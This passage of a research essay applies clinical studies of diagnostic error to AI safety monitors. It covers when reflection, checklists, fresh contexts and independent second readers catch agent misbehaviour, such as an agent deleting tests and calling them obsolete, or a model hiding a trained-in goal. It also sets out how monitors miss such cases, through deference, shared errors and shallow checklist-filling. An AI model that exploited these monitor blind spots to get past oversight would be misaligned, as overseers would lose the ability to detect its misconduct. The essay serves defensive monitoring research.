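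The developer also has to decide which verdicts the monitor should review. In a hypothetical example, a review corrects 20% of wrong verdicts and reverses 2% of right ones. If 95% of first verdicts are right, reviewing 1,000 of them corrects 10 errors and introduces 19. If the monitor reviews only uncertain cases, where 70% of its first verdicts are right, reviewing 1,000 corrects 60 errors and introduces 14. This matches the clinical trials, in which reflection helped with hard cases and made no difference on easy ones.

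Every review that needs reflection should include the instruction to reflect. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022) taught residents the procedure by having them study examples and explain it on video. One to three weeks later, the residents used it no more than a control group did, and their diagnoses were no more accurate. Software can insert the instruction automatically, which is easier than getting a busy doctor to remember it.

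### Fresh context or longer thought

Letting a model think for longer does not always improve its review of its own verdict. Extra reasoning helped with weighing evidence in the protein experiment by Filbry and colleagues, but it did not reliably make Claude Sonnet 4 judge its own code more fairly, and it made the models tested by Feng and colleagues settle on a diagnosis earlier. A model that starts from its own earlier words and treats them as sound can use the extra reasoning to defend them. A fresh context removes that starting point. The direct comparison between a fresh context and longer reasoning is limited to one model and one kind of task, so it is a reason to try a fresh context first but does not prove that longer reasoning is useless.

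Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the transcript and the action into a new context before asking for a judgement. This takes more computing than a follow-up question because the system can't reuse its earlier processing of the text. The difference could be substantial for a long session, so the developer may want to do this only for actions that are uncertain or hard to undo.

Even in a new conversation, the agent's claim that the test was obsolete is still in the transcript and could mislead the monitor. If the developer also copies over the first verdict, the monitor will again see its own answer, or will read it as someone else's and defer to it. Mamede and Schmidt think a review needs a tentative diagnosis to work on. A developer can provide one without revealing the verdict by listing several explanations in random order and asking the monitor to complete the table for each. The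 monitor will still have the same gaps in its knowledge, which only a different reader could fill.

Neither Khullar and colleagues nor Kumaran and colleagues gave their models a reflection table, so its value for monitors is still unknown. To test it, a developer could have a model produce its own actions, some of them bad, and then review them with and without the table, both in the original conversation and in a fresh one. The developer should count harmful and helpful changes of verdict separately. For doctors, a plain second look did as well as the full table. If the same is true for models reviewing in a fresh conversation, the developer can leave the table out.

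## Bias training and general checklists

Guided reflection takes several minutes per case, and the residents who had learned it did not use it unless prompted. Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, has proposed the less demanding remedy of teaching doctors about cognitive biases and training them to pause whenever one might be affecting their judgment.

Croskerry starts from psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). On this account, many wrong diagnoses come from unchecked fast thinking. A doctor who knows the biases can watch for situations where they tend to occur and deliberately switch to slow thinking, which Croskerry calls a cognitive forcing strategy. For example, the strategy against search satisficing is to look for a second injury every time you find a first.

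General checklists give similar advice in writing. One of them, TWED, covers threats to life or limb, whether the diagnosis is wrong and what else it could be, the evidence, and "dispositional factors" such as tiredness or anger. *Demystifying cognitive bias in the diagnostic process for frontline clinicians and educators* (Cunningham, Cook and colleagues, 2025) lists other common advice, such as slowing down, admitting uncertainty and asking for feedback.

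### Teaching students about two biases

*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled trial of this training in medical students. The researchers gave 145 final-year students at McMaster University in Canada a 90-minute seminar on search satisficing and availability bias. The students practised on cases, got feedback and discussed other situations where the same biases occur. Another 46 students had that time for private study instead.

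More than three weeks later, all 191 took an exam that included six test cases. Two had a second diagnosis that was easy to overlook, such as a dislocated finger joint in a patient with a broken hand. Two had only one diagnosis and were included to identify students who searched too much. In the other two, an uncommon disease resembled a common one.

| | Trained students | Control group |
|---|---|---|
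| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Found it, among those who looked | 54% | 48% |
| Reported a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Recognised the uncommon disease | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Both groups reported a second diagnosis when there was none more often than they looked for one when it was there. The students were willing to keep looking but had trouble telling a real second finding from an imagined one, and a seminar on the danger of stopping early does not teach them how to tell the difference.

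The trial has serious weaknesses. The researchers trained the first eight groups of students that came through the emergency department and used the next three as controls, so assignment was not random. With so few controls, they could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. In the cases with only one real diagnosis, 77% of the trained students named it, compared with 55% of the control group. That gap is larger than any difference in the table. The seminar could have caused it, or it could have arisen because the two groups came from different school years.

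Sherbino and colleagues suggest that beginners may gain little from bias training because they already reason slowly, and that experienced doctors might benefit more. Training has worked elsewhere. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) cites a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals learned about cognitive errors and how to counter them, then made fewer errors on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. That training focused on a single disorder, so the participants may have learned about the disorder as well as about biases.

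### A mnemonic that its users liked

Students may forget a seminar after three weeks. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, avoided this problem by putting the reminder next to each case. Their mnemonic, SLOW, stands for "Sure?", "Look/Lacking/Link", "Opposite" (consider the opposite) and "Worst-case scenario". Medical students and doctors of all grades solved ten online cases, nearly all written to trigger a particular bias. A randomly chosen half had to complete the SLOW checklist after each case before moving on.

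The SLOW group solved 2.8 cases on average and the control group 3.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases with SLOW to 0.45 more. O'Sullivan and Schofield think the trial may have been too small, since they wanted about 168 participants and only 76 of the 300 volunteers gave usable answers. But they had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10%. If that means one more correct case in ten, the interval rules it out, at least for people who finish such a test.

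In separate interviews, 20 students and doctors solved the cases while thinking aloud, most of them with SLOW. They liked it and felt that it made them more accurate and thoughtful. SLOW was meant to slow people down, but in the trial the SLOW group took 24.5 minutes and the control group 22.7, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers wonder whether some participants just clicked through the boxes. A monitor's report that it has carefully considered the alternatives deserves similar suspicion.

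According to the interviews, people who considered the opposite often kept their diagnosis but made a safer plan in case it was wrong. The trial could not measure this possible benefit. A monitor could similarly judge a deletion probably benign but save a copy of the file before allowing it. An experiment that scores only verdicts would not detect this improvement.

A reminder to pause also does little to help someone who does not know what to do next. Only one of 74 participants solved the base-rate case, which required considering how common a disease is. Practitioners in the American survey by Morgan and colleagues had the same difficulty.

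### Two kinds of checklist, and some normal cases

*Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019) compared a general checklist about biases with a content checklist. The researchers had 61 trainees, 40 in their first year after medical school and 21 experienced cardiology fellows, read 20 ECGs with one of the two checklists or with none. They had designed half the ECGs to invite a biased reading, and the trainees made many more errors on those.

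Neither checklist significantly improved accuracy. The paper suggests that checklists may still help novices, but the checklists' effect did not differ significantly between the novices and the fellows. This result also doesn't support the idea that bias training fails in students only because they are beginners.

Most checklist trials leave out healthy patients. This is a serious gap for a monitor, because nearly everything it reads is benign. Researchers in Rotterdam gave 42 first-year general practice residents nine ECGs, three of them normal. A week later, the residents read the same nine again with either a bias checklist or a content checklist, and nobody told them the ECGs were the same. The table shows their average accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

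| | First reading, no checklist | Second reading, content checklist | Second reading, bias checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECGs | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Simple abnormal ECGs | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Complex abnormal ECGs | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Seconds per ECG | 189 | 143 | 144 |

The checklists did not lead the residents to see disease in normal ECGs, which is mildly reassuring about false alarms. The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Because no group read the ECGs a second time without a checklist, practice could explain both the gain and the faster reading. The checklists also did not change what the residents did next. When residents mishandled a patient with a normal or simple ECG, they nearly always did so by sending the patient to a cardiologist unnecessarily.

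The more accurate residents also tended more strongly to be the more confident ones on the second reading. Differences in accuracy accounted for 40% of the variation in confidence between residents, up from 14% on the first. This does not show whether a resident who felt sure about a particular ECG was more likely to be right about it, which is what a hospital or a monitor's developer would want to know.

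### Real patients

The trial of diagnosis lists in real clinics, which found no significant benefit, involved 14 physicians and 100 patients. Seven of the physicians read a list of possible causes aloud after examining each patient, usually with the patient in the room. Their average error rate was 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the seven who worked as usual. That improvement would be valuable if real, but the trial was far too small to establish that. The investigators calculated that they would have needed 230 patients in each group to detect a fall in errors from 20% to 10%. The gap was wider among emergency physicians, 19% against 45%, but this compares three physicians with two.

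The physicians with lists considered 6.5 diagnoses per patient, compared with 3.4 for the others. Yet reading the list corrected a diagnosis for only one of the 53 patients. That patient had swollen legs, and the physician correctly changed the suspected cause from kidney failure to two medicines. A monitor could likewise write down more explanations and still return the same answer.

### Small gains in the pooled evidence

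*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) is a meta-analysis of 29 controlled studies with 2,732 participants. The studies' results varied a good deal, but much less after the analysis excluded three studies that had trained participants with the tool before measuring its effect. The remaining 26 gave a combined effect size of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29).

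If individual accuracy again has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, this is a gain of about 5 points, or one more correct diagnosis in every 20 cases. That is roughly half the gain Prakash and colleagues found for guided reflection. The analysis defined "cognitive reasoning tool" broadly enough to include reflection as well as checklists, and it found no significant differences between subgroups. It therefore supports the view that structured tools help slightly, but it provides little evidence about general checklists in particular.

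*Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, 2022) counted results instead of pooling them. Of the 14 checklists that researchers had tested for an effect on diagnosis, seven helped, six did not, and one had mixed results. The successes came mostly from weaker experiments. Four of the five before-and-after studies reported a significant improvement, compared with two of the six randomised trials. In a before-and-after study, people diagnose first without the checklist and then with it, so some of the gain may come from a second look.

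Such findings do not always replicate. TWED users scored 18.5 out of 50 on five cases, compared with 12.5 for people without it, but a similar study with ten cases found no improvement. Even randomised trials of much the same task have produced different results. In an earlier trial by Sibbald, doctors corrected 27% of their ECG errors with a checklist and 4% without one, whereas the 2019 trial found no significant effect.

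Al-Khafaji and colleagues also compared the checklists by content. Checklists of actions, such as taking a history or measuring an interval on the ECG, reduced errors in five of seven evaluations. Those that addressed the doctor's thinking reduced errors in four of ten. The categories overlap, and with such small numbers the difference could easily be due to chance, but it fits an explanation of why checklists have worked so much better elsewhere in medicine.

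### Why checklists work in surgery

Checklists have reduced infections from tubes placed in large veins and made surgery safer. AHRQ points out that these checklists consist of very specific tasks. The infection checklist begins with staff washing their hands with soap, and the surgical one with confirming who the patient is. Such checklists prevent slips and lapses, where someone has the right plan but loses concentration or forgets a step.

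A doctor who diagnoses vasculitis when the patient has a tumour makes a different kind of mistake, because the plan itself is wrong. Diagnostic checklists often include the question "What else can it be?", which prompts doctors to reconsider their work without suggesting what they might have missed. AHRQ suspects that even existing content checklists may not be specific enough.

The distinction is useful, but monitors make both kinds of error. When Claude Code's monitor recognised a dangerous command but didn't check whether the user's approval covered it, the error was closer to a skipped step than to a wrong theory. A monitor that never generates gaming as a possible explanation makes a planning error. A task list might help with the first kind of error, but the second requires giving the monitor either the missing explanation or an instruction specific enough to uncover it.

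Developers can turn some general questions into tasks that software can verify:

| General question | Task that could replace it | What software can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Have I considered alternatives? | Give a probability for each explanation on the list, including "other" | The answer contains all the probabilities |
| Have I seen enough evidence? | Open the file history and search for the feature that the test covered | The log shows both steps |
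| Does the user want this? | Quote the words that authorise this particular action | The user wrote those words |
| What is the worst case? | Find out whether version history can restore the file | The monitor ran the query |

These tasks are examples, and each verifies less than a developer would like. If a user did write "clean up the PR", the quotation would pass the software check even though those words never authorised a forced overwrite. The monitor still has to judge what the words mean. But the task puts the questionable quotation in the record, where a second reader can see it.

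### Missing knowledge or biased thinking

Researchers disagree about why bias training has done so badly. Norman, who worked on both the McMaster seminar trial and the 2019 ECG trial, thinks it treats the wrong cause. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, he, Pelaccia and colleagues give knowledge the central role in diagnostic expertise. On this view, doctors usually go wrong because they lack some piece of knowledge or fail to recall it, and slower thinking cannot supply it.

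The two accounts make different predictions:

| | If biases cause most errors | If missing knowledge causes most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Experienced doctors make about as many errors as beginners | Experienced doctors make fewer |
| Hurrying | Doctors make more errors | Doctors make few extra errors |
| Best remedy | Learning to recognise biases | Learning or recalling the relevant facts |

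The evidence suggests that diagnostic errors come more from gaps in knowledge than from hasty or biased reasoning. Senior residents usmake fewer errors than junior ones. In several experiments, doctors were about equally accurate whether they were told to hurry or to be thorough, although severe time pressure did make beginners less accurate. Training doctors to recognise biases has mostly failed, but residents in a study by Mamede resisted being misled by a case after they practised using clinical findings to tell similar diseases apart.

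Monteiro and colleagues (2015) let residents return to any case they had just diagnosed. The residents were more likely to return to cases they had got wrong, so they had some sense of which answers might be wrong. But they changed their answer in only 8% of those cases, which suggests that noticing possible errors was not their main difficulty.

Still, the predictions don't separate the two accounts as cleanly as the table suggests. Experience could make doctors less biased as well as more knowledgeable, so the first row is a weak test. A remedy's failure also doesn't prove that it targeted the wrong cause. People may be unable to train away a bias that causes their errors, just as they continue to see an optical illusion after someone explains it. The trial that compared the two remedies directly, Sibbald's, found no clear benefit from either.

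In defence of bias training, *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) argues that in most malpractice cases over diagnostic errors, the doctor failed to consider the right diagnosis rather than lacked knowledge. It cites a study of closed malpractice claims in which 79% of the cases due to diagnostic error included a "failure of judgment". O'Sullivan and Schofield say they wrote their cases to be solvable without advanced knowledge, yet people of every grade did badly.

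The malpractice evidence is weaker than it looks because it fits both accounts. A doctor may fail to consider a disease because they settled too early on another one, or because they lack the usable knowledge that would bring it to mind from the findings. The case file would look the same either way. Malpractice claims are also a poor sample of errors, since they over-represent serious harm.

Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for emergency medicine residents, reads the mixed research more favourably and says it tends to show a benefit "over a variety of outcome measures". The choice of measure matters a great deal. Residents often report that they have learned about biases, and the people who tried SLOW thought it helped them, but neither result means they made fewer wrong diagnoses. Cunningham and colleagues, who support teaching about bias, acknowledge that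 errors have not fallen correspondingly as attention to bias has grown over the past decade. They suggest that the academic knowledge may not have reached enough practising doctors.

Both sides are probably describing part of the same failure. A striking detail draws a doctor towards one disease, and the doctor accepts that diagnosis because they don't know a fact that would contradict it. If so, the most useful lesson teaches that fact, because a reminder about availability bias leaves the doctor to work out what to look for.

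### Whether the labels mean anything

Bias training depends on doctors being able to recognise a bias when they see one, and the study by Zwaan and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they can. The physicians in the study were swayed by hindsight, and they agreed on whether a particular bias was present barely more often than they would have by chance. Their agreement ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If experienced physicians cannot agree on which bias a written case contains, a student has little chance of identifying one in their own thinking as it happens.

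*Premature closure?* (Dhaliwal, 2017), a commentary in the same issue of the journal, questions whether premature closure explains errors. This doubt is reasonable, because if reviewers use the term whenever a doctor stopped looking for other diagnoses and turned out to be wrong, it restates the outcome without explaining it. To avoid this, reviewers have to judge the decision to stop by what the doctor could have known at the time.

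Researchers also disagree about definitions. Cunningham and colleagues treat anchoring as a form of confirmation bias, but *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* argues that the two are separate and need different remedies. It recommends a delay or several initial hypotheses to counter anchoring, and a deliberate search for contrary evidence to counter confirmation bias. If that is right, training doctors against the wrong bias will achieve little.

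The paper proposes an experiment to separate them. Some doctors would see a neutral cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and others a meaningful one, such as a diagnosis suggested by the patient. Half of each group would write down their hypotheses before seeing the cue and half afterwards. Researchers would also record which tests the doctors ordered. If doctors mainly ordered tests that could support the suggested diagnosis, that would point to confirmation bias.

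This is a sensible design, but matching remedies to biases is still mostly a proposal. The McMaster seminar paired each of its two biases with a specific countermeasure and produced no clear benefit. The four-condition experiment would be easier to run on a monitor, because the same monitor can read the same transcript under each condition with no memory of the others. The neutral cue could be a session number, and the meaningful cue could be a comment calling the session a routine clean-up. A log of the files the monitor opened would take the place of the tests a doctor orders.

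The same paper notes that anchors can also improve judgement. Telling a doctor how common a disease is gives them a better starting point than their own guess. A developer could tell a monitor how often test deletions turn out to be gaming. This would help only if the figure were about right, because the verdict on the deleted test depended heavily on that figure.

### Which of these problems a monitor shares

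Some of the reasons these methods fail with doctors do not apply to a monitor. Doctors may forget what they learned in a seminar, but a developer can put the instruction in every prompt. A monitor also does not tire of a checklist by the end of a shift, as a doctor might.

General instructions do change how models behave. The word "Wait", which does little more than force a pause, worked on Tsui's models. The safety prompt worked on Handler's models, and the one-line warning about unreliable reviews worked on Brown's judge. By comparison, the McMaster seminar had no detectable effect on most of what it was meant to change.

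The warning in Brown's experiment, however, named the source of the problem. A monitor told only to "beware of cognitive bias" has to find the source itself, and it may not be able to. The judges in *The Silent Judge*, for example, never mentioned the labels that had swayed them. If a developer had asked whether anything irrelevant had influenced them, they might well have answered no.

Missing knowledge is a problem for monitors too, but their gaps differ from students'. A strong model can define premature closure and explain dozens of biases, so teaching it the definitions would probably add little. It is more likely to lack specific facts, such as how often users of this program delete tests they have just written. This fits the experiment by Feng and colleagues, in which a guide to distinguishing findings helped the main model far more than a general check on the evidence.

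A monitor can also fill in a checklist without doing the checks, perhaps more convincingly than a doctor who clicks through a web form. When asked whether it has considered alternatives, it can write a fluent paragraph about each one without opening another file. Asking whether it has enough evidence is useless if it answers yes both with and without the decisive file.

### More caution or better judgement

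When a general prompt changes a monitor's verdicts, it may only make the monitor more likely to flag any case, good or bad. The developer could get the same result by lowering the flagging threshold. A useful checklist would help the monitor tell bad cases from good ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to separate the two effects:

- *d′* = *z*(1 − miss rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

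Here *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the monitor flags good and bad cases at the same rate. Under the usual assumptions, changing how readily a monitor flags cases leaves *d′* unchanged, and *d′* rises only if the monitor gets better at distinguishing good cases from bad ones.

The comparison by Yang and colleagues provides suitable numbers. Their evidence format worked rather like a general checklist, since it made the same demands whatever the case. Their overall error rates give these values:

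| Monitor | *d′*, direct verdict | *d′*, with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Three of the monitors missed less misbehaviour with the evidence format only because they flagged more. They became slightly worse at telling misbehaviour from benign work, while Qwen3-14B became clearly better at it. The calculation behind this comparison is rough, because it combines three kinds of misbehaviour and assumes that suspicion scores follow a bell curve. But it suggests that the same general instruction can help one model tell the two apart and only make another flag more.

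"Consider the opposite" carries a particular risk of this kind. Most verdicts are "benign", so the opposite is nearly always misbehaviour, and the prompt would usually push the monitor towards flagging. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models tend to give too much weight to opinions that contradict them, and a model might treat its own counter-argument the same way. A more balanced prompt would have the monitor work out what evidence should exist if the action were benign and what should exist if it were not, then look for both.

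### Testing a checklist on the same cases twice

Testing a checklist on doctors is hard because a doctor who has seen a case remembers it. The researchers in Rotterdam could not separate the effect of their checklists from that of practice. An AI monitor can read the same transcript with and without the checklist in two fresh contexts, so neither reading affects the other.

This also makes small effects much easier to detect. Suppose a monitor misses 120 of 400 transcripts of known misbehaviour without a checklist and 100 of 400 with one. If these were two separate sets of transcripts, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine. If they were the same 400 transcripts, and the checklist corrected 30 misses and caused 10 new ones, chance would produce a split that uneven only about twice in a thousand. A developer can often run such a test in a day, while the clinic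 trial took three years to reach 100 patients.

Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the developer should run the version without the checklist twice to see how many verdicts change anyway. The developer should also compare the checklist with a plain instruction to reread the transcript, because the checklist is worth its extra length only if it does better.

The test should include many ordinary benign transcripts, just as the Rotterdam experiment included normal ECGs, and the developer should record which files the monitor opened as well as its verdicts. If a general checklist changes neither the files opened nor the verdicts, the developer can drop it. If it increases both misses and false alarms, the developer should drop it, however useful the monitor rated it.

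## Independent second readers and assigned critics

A second reader may not have the same gaps in its knowledge as the first monitor, whereas a checklist or a fresh context leaves those gaps in place. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram for this reason. A developer can give a transcript to two monitors, but the second will miss any mistakes it shares with the first.

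### What a second reader can add

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of misbehaviour, and the system flags an action if either monitor flags it. If their errors are independent, the second monitor misses a fifth of what the first one missed, so 4% gets past both. If they miss exactly the same actions, 20% still gets past both.

The same rule raises false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of benign actions and these errors are also independent, at least one of them wrongly flags 9.75%. The developer can choose other rules:

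| Rule, with independent errors | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 20% | 5% |
| Flag if either of two monitors flags | 4% | 9.75% |
| Flag only if both monitors flag | 36% | 0.25% |
| Flag if at least two of three monitors flag | 10.4% | 0.7% |

With two monitors, each rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a majority of three reduces both. If the monitors always make the same errors, every rule gives error rates of 20% and 5%.

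Real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each monitor has a miss rate of *m* and their misses have a correlation of *r*, then

- share missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

A correlation of 0.5 would put the pair's miss rate at 12%, halfway between 4% and 20%.

A second monitor that reads only the actions the first one flagged can remove false alarms but cannot catch misses. The written second look in Claude Code's monitor works this way. To catch misses, a second monitor has to read actions that the first one passed, and the first one passes nearly all actions.

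### Mammograms and pooled diagnoses

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, applied several voting rules to radiologists' independent readings of mammograms, including a simple majority and a quorum, which recalls a patient once a set number of readers vote to do so. Each rule recalled more of the patients with cancer and fewer of those without it than single radiologists did. The *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports weaker results. It cites a study in which extra independent readings of mammograms modestly increased cancer detection, and it reports that second opinions on tissue samples and medical images had mixed effects.

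Pooling judgments works best among readers of similar ability. In 2016, Kurvers and colleagues simulated groups using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, the groups followed either the majority or the most confident doctor. They beat their best member when the doctors were about equally accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much. Weaker readers can outvote a stronger one, or be more confident while wrong.

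Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, pooled whole ranked lists of diagnoses. They used 1,572 teaching cases from an online platform where doctors and medical students work independently. A diagnosis earned one point for each person who ranked it first, half a point for each who ranked it second, and so on. The researchers counted the pooled answer as right if the correct diagnosis had one of the three highest totals.

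| People pooled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 75.0% |
| 5 | 80.3% |
| 9 | 85.6% |

Pairs of non-specialists even scored 77.7% on cases where a single specialist in the relevant field scored 66.3%.

Some of the gain may come from the scoring, because a pooled list had up to three chances to be right, while someone who entered only one diagnosis had one. But when the researchers took one diagnosis from each person and one from the group, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points.

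These doctors' errors were probably not independent either. If they had been, at least one member of a pair would have listed the right diagnosis in 86% of cases, but the pairs' pooled lists included it in only 75%. Pooling explains part of the shortfall, because it can push a right diagnosis out of the top three, but some cases are also hard for everyone.

Nearly 80% of the participants were students or doctors in training, and the cases already contained the findings they needed. The experiment therefore shows that pooling helps people interpret evidence, but not that a second doctor would order a test the first had overlooked.

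### Groups of physicians and models

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, added language models to such groups. They used 2,133 cases from the same platform, with 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians and others from five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They weighted the models by their accuracy on a separate set of cases and gave all physicians the same weight.

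Groups that combined physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one physician helped every model, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases a model had missed, and a group of five physicians listed it in 55% to 65%.

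Physicians listed the right diagnosis in about 51% of all cases, but less often in the cases the models missed. The physicians' errors overlapped with the models', but the models' errors overlapped with each other's even more. When two models were both wrong, they were much more likely to rank the same wrong diagnosis first than a physician and a model who were both wrong.

All five models date from 2023 or 2024. A current model would miss fewer of these cases, and the ones it still missed might be hard for physicians too. The study is better evidence for combining readers who make different errors than for exactly how much adding a physician would help today.

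### When the second reader sees the first opinion

In all these studies, people made their diagnoses without seeing anyone else's. A second reader who sees the first opinion may defer to it. In tests by Brown and colleagues, a confident expert's note made judges give up 31% of their correct verdicts.

Suppose a first monitor's verdict of "benign" had the same effect on a second monitor. When the first monitor missed misbehaviour, the second would initially catch it 80% of the time but then abandon 31% of those correct verdicts. The pair would miss 9% of misbehaviour instead of 4%. Two monitors that never saw each other's verdicts would also miss 9% if their errors had a correlation of 0.31. Another monitor's label may be less persuasive than an expert's note, so the actual increase in misses could be smaller.

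The first reader may also have noticed something useful. To keep that information, each reader can record a verdict before seeing the other's, and the two can compare their evidence when they disagree. But if both approve an action for the same bad reason, there is no disagreement to investigate.

### How far models' errors coincide

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)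 also found that models become more similar as they become more capable.

A second reader from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the first. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had newer models judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small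 open one was only 0.07.

The table applies these correlations to a pair of monitors that each miss 20% of misbehaviour and wrongly flag 5% of benign actions. The pair flags an action if either monitor does. The last column shows how much misbehaviour a single monitor would miss if the developer lowered its threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the pair. It uses the same bell-curve assumption as the *d′* calculation for checklists.

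| Correlation between the monitors' errors | Missed by the pair | False alarms from the pair | Missed by one monitor with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 9.8% | 12% |
| 0.07 (leading model and small open model) | 5% | 9.4% | 12% |
| 0.56 (GPT, Claude and Grok) | 13% | 7.1% | 15% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 20% | 5.0% | 20% |

The second monitor does only slightly better than a lower threshold when the correlation is 0.56, and lowering the threshold requires no extra computing. It does much better when the correlation is 0.07, but that row is based on the assumption that the small model monitors as well as the leading one.

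This assumption is doubtful because the small judges in the experiment were right on only 66% of pairs. The figures imply that a small judge was right on roughly 57% of the pairs that a leading judge got wrong, compared with 50% for a coin flip. A coin flip's errors are also independent of any judge's, so a low correlation is not enough to make a good second reader. Yang and colleagues found that the most balanced monitors were mostly proprietary models, while open ones tended to miss a lot or raise many false alarms. If either of two monitors can raise a flag, a weak one adds its false alarms to the total.

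Mixing strong and weak judges had uneven results in the experiment. On the 400 pairs, a majority vote of 11 strong and weak judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the mixed group scored 71.3% and the three leading models 68.0%, a difference of about ten pairs. Voting did not help the three leading models on that dataset, since they averaged 71% individually.

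### Why agreement can mislead

A developer may want to treat unanimous agreement among several monitors as near-certainty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much such agreement is worth. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used a standard formula to convert the judges' average error correlation into a number of independent votes:

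- effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges can never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges' unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for those of independent judges.

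The answer key makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. It uses the majority answer from 100 people, who disagreed on many of the items, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators did not choose.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so the correlation depends partly on which questions are asked. The human range comes from earlier research, and the gap may partly reflect different kinds of questions.

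Majority voting can also waste the differences that do exist between models. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible trio from 30 models and had each trio vote on exam questions. The vote beat the trio's best member in only 10% of trios. Yet in every trio, another member correctly answered some questions that the best one got wrong. The vote usually discarded those answers because only one model had given them. A system that acts on a flag from either monitor would keep correct flags that only one monitor raised, but it would also act on more false alarms.

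All these correlations come from exam questions, forecasts and comparisons of text. Monitors that read long transcripts could share more errors, for instance if the same reassuring comment misleads them all, or fewer, if they open different files. A developer should measure the overlap on transcripts of known misbehaviour, separately for misses and false alarms.

### Pooled auditing agents

AI investigators can also reach premature closure. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that looks for a hidden goal in a model trained to keep it secret. The agent can talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. The agent found the goal in 13% of single investigations, and Anthropic reports that it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, the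 success rate rose to 42%.

Much of this gain could come from more attempts. If four independent investigations each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. With ten, the figure would be 75%. A pool of ten that reached only 42% would have fallen well short, either because its members pursued the same wrong ideas or because the pooling agent didn't recognise the right answer. The pool also used much more computing than a single investigation. Anthropic had developed its agents on the same hidden-goal exercise, so both success rates may be unrepresentative of other audits.

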